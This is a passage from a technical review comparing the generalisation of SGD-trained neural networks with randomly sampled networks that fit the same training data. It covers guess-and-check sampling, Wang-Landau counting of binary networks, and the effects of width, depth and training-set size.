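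In one test, SGD and random sampling each produced 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large initial weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for the random draws. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the random draws stayed about the same. These networks use ReLU units and have no constant terms, so multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number doesn't change the predicted labels. The average test error of the random draws was more than four times that of the networks SGD trained from standard initial weights.

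Peleg and Hein also tested this bias more directly by starting SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted all the training examples, but further training improved the test accuracy of almost every one, to about the level SGD reaches from an ordinary start. If SGD were not biased towards some interpolating networks over others, the average test accuracy would have stayed the same.

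The two teams also disagreed about the effect of width. Chiang's team compared networks at equal loss after dividing each network's outputs by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights), and found that random draws improved as networks became wider. But the Frobenius norm can grow with width even when the outputs don't. For example, a layer that copies n numbers has a norm of √n, even though it leaves them unchanged. When Peleg and Hein divided by the steepest slope of the network's output that they found on the training and test images, random draws got worse as networks became wider.

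Average test accuracy needs no such correction. By that measure, extra width hardly affected the randomly drawn networks but clearly helped those trained with SGD, whose margins also grew. Extra depth lowered the accuracy of the randomly drawn networks, while the accuracy of the SGD-trained networks either fell or stayed the same. The results were similar for three architectures and several pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

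All of this applies to very small training sets, with at most 32 examples, because the cost of guess-and-check grows exponentially with their number.

### Counting networks that are too rare to draw

The Wang–Landau method avoids this limit by estimating how many networks there are at each level of training and test accuracy. Fugao Wang and David Landau introduced it in 2001 to count the states of physical systems at each energy. Pakman and colleagues used it for networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Let g(A, Q) be the current estimate of the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. At first, all the estimates are equal. The program then repeats these steps:

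1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Move to the new network with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above one. Otherwise keep the old network.
3. Multiply the estimate for the accuracies of the current network by a factor f, which starts at about 2.72, and count one visit to them.
4. When the visits are spread almost evenly over all pairs of accuracies, replace f by its square root and start the count again.

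The program stops when f is within about 0.001% of one. To see why the estimates become accurate, suppose that 1,000 networks have one pair of accuracies and 10 have another, and that step 1 proposes each of the 1,010 equally often. At first the program spends about 99% of its steps in the larger group, so that group's estimate rises much faster. Once that estimate is 100 times the other, the program accepts every proposed move out of the larger group but only 1% of the moves into it. This exactly offsets the difference in size, so the program visits both groups equally often. So when the visits are even, the estimates are in proportion to the true numbers.

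Among networks with perfect training accuracy, a random draw would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the one with the highest count.

### Typical networks that beat trained ones

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) used an early version of this approach on a small network that separates two spirals of points. Typical networks that fitted the training data had very high test accuracy.

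Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended the work to larger networks with real-valued weights. They treated each weight as the position of an atom and the training loss as the energy, then simulated molecular motion to change all the weights at once. Because the weights are real-valued, the method estimates volumes of weight space instead of numbers of networks. These volumes could be infinite if the weights were unlimited, so they kept every weight between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the width of the network.

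They then compared typical networks with trained networks at the same training loss. On 250 MNIST images, typical convolutional networks with 362 weights had a test accuracy of about 76% at a loss of 0.04, while those trained with SGD reached 68%. Typical networks also did better at predicting house prices and classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. When predicting a property of polymers with a language model, they did slightly better than trained networks or about as well.

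As a check, Yang and colleagues ran an ordinary simulation of molecular motion on the MNIST network, without trying to even out the visits. Test accuracy slowly rose towards 76%, even between moments with almost the same training loss. Accuracy improved here as the network moved towards a typical one, whereas when Peleg and Hein started SGD from random interpolating networks, it improved as the network moved away from a typical one.

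The advantage of typical networks shrank as the networks became wider. On a regression task with 250 training points, it disappeared at a width of 1,000, or about a million weights. The comparison on that task was with networks trained by Adam, a variant of SGD, because plain SGD did much worse.

Supporters of the volume hypothesis can count all these results in its favour, but the evidence for Gibbs learning as a model of training is more mixed. A random draw predicts the widest network's accuracy well but overestimates the MNIST network's accuracy by eight percentage points.

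*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports an even larger advantage for typical networks in grokking, where a network starts to generalise only long after it has fitted its training data. It attributes this to gradient descent "cooling" the weights too quickly and trapping them in poor solutions. A large gap is unsurprising, because grokking by definition includes a period when the trained network fits the data but generalises badly.

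### From 30 to 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the studies disagreed because they used training sets of different sizes. They tested this on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, with 30, 300 and 600 training examples divided equally among ten classes. Their basic network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 binary weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had 151,862 weights.

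For comparison, they trained the same networks with a method that keeps a real-valued copy of each weight, updates it by gradient descent and uses only its sign in the network. Full-batch training used all the examples at every step, and mini-batch training used a tenth or a sixth of them. The table shows how many percentage points higher each one's test accuracy was than that of a random draw.

| Data and network | Full-batch lead at 30, 300 and 600 examples | Mini-batch lead at 30, 300 and 600 examples |
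|---|---|---|
| MNIST, basic | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, basic | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

Gradient training led by 17 to 30 points at 30 examples and by 5 to 14 points at 600. The average lead fell from 25 points at 30 examples to 12 at 300, then only to 9.6 at 600. In four of the twelve comparisons, the lead rose between 300 and 600 examples, but by less than the spread between training runs, so these rises may be due to chance.

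A substantial gap therefore remained at 600 examples. On MNIST, full-batch training of the basic network reached 88.5% accuracy, while a random draw would have had 75.0%. The trained networks' accuracy was outside the ten-point range that the count covered, and networks that good must be an extremely small share of those that fit the data.

Both risks fall as the training set grows, so a shrinking gap in percentage points doesn't prove that the two methods are converging. For the basic network on MNIST, the risk of a random draw was 1.7 times that of full-batch training at 30 examples, 2.0 times at 300 and 2.2 times at 600. Between 30 and 600 examples, this ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. At large loads, the risk of a random consistent perceptron stays at about 1.25 times that of the maximum-margin one, even as the difference between their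 risks shrinks towards zero.

Full-batch training was more accurate than mini-batch training in 16 of the 18 settings, so mini-batches did not produce the advantage of gradient training. Mini-batch results were closer to those of a random draw, as one might expect if extra noise weakens the bias. But they also varied more between runs in most settings, so the noise may just have made training less reliable.

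### Sample size is not the whole explanation

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. Their results support the first claim. But sample size can't fully explain their disagreement with Yang and colleagues, whose MNIST network had only 250 training images. With 300 images, Pakman's randomly drawn networks were still 6 to 17 points behind those trained by gradient descent.

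One difference between these two experiments is the number of examples per weight, which was about 0.7 for Yang's tiny network and 0.004 for Pakman's basic one. Adding weights lowers this ratio, so the difference fits the finding that the advantage of typical networks disappears as width grows.

The studies also sampled from different sets of networks. Yang's team compared networks with the same low training loss. If its weights are limited in size, a classifier can reach a low loss only by getting most examples right by a large margin, so their typical networks probably had such margins already. Mingard's team similarly required outputs close to +1 or −1. The two studies in which random draws did clearly worse, by Peleg and Hein and by Pakman's team, required only correct labels, as Gibbs learning does. Much of the benefit of gradient descent could therefore come from the margins it produces.

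Margins may not fully explain why trained networks generalise better than random ones. Peleg and Hein also examined networks after a single pass of SGD, when their normalised losses were similar to those of randomly drawn networks. At equal normalised loss, the trained networks still had better test accuracy.

Binary weights are another possible cause of the remaining gap in Pakman's experiments. In binary perceptrons, typical solutions are isolated, and learning algorithms find rare clusters of solutions that generalise better. If the same is true of binary networks, some of gradient training's advantage would not carry over to networks with real-valued weights. Sampling one real-valued network both by loss and by labels alone, at the same training-set size, would help to separate these explanations, but nobody has yet done this.

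### Width and depth in theory

In the low-rank matrix problem that Alexander and colleagues study, random draws fail as width grows, while gradient descent can still succeed. They describe this as the first canonical case in which guess-and-check is provably worse than gradient descent.

Gradient descent's bias toward low rank suits this problem. With two weight matrices and small, balanced initial weights, each component of the product grows at a rate proportional to its current size. The components that the data support most strongly therefore grow first while the others stay near zero, so the product tends to have low rank. In a very wide network, a random draw has no preference for low rank.

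A randomly drawn network of infinite width can still generalise well on other tasks. The Gaussian process that Mingard's team used describes infinitely wide networks, and it classified digits well. The outputs of such a network are correlated for similar images, so fitting one image gives information about others, whereas fitting one of the orthogonal measurements in the matrix problem gives no information about the rest.

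Depth helps random draws in the matrix problem, but it hurt them in Peleg and Hein's experiments and had a mixed effect in Pakman's. These results are compatible because the benefit of depth depends on the target.

For some problems, the choice between the two methods stops mattering once there is enough data. The zero-risk theorem of Yoshida and colleagues holds for any distribution with a density over the solutions, however strongly it favours some of them. If gradient descent from random initial weights reaches exact solutions with such a distribution, it also has zero risk. But most of the experiments studied classification, which the theorem doesn't cover.

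### The scale of the tests

All these experiments are small by current standards. Mingard and colleagues used up to 45,000 training examples, but only by replacing random networks with a Gaussian process. Among the studies that sampled weights directly, Yang and colleagues used the most training images, 2,500 from CIFAR-10, with a network of 43,604 weights. Their million-weight network learned a function of only two input numbers. Most of the other tests were classification tasks with at most a few hundred examples.

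Scherlis and Belrose studied a much larger network, the language model with 31 million weights, but did not compare its predictions with those of random draws. Counting networks at that scale would take far more computation than the existing experiments. Pakman and colleagues had to test a network on all the training images and 10,000 test images at every step of the Wang–Landau method. Their longest run, for 151,862 binary weights and 600 training images, took 645 hours (almost four weeks).
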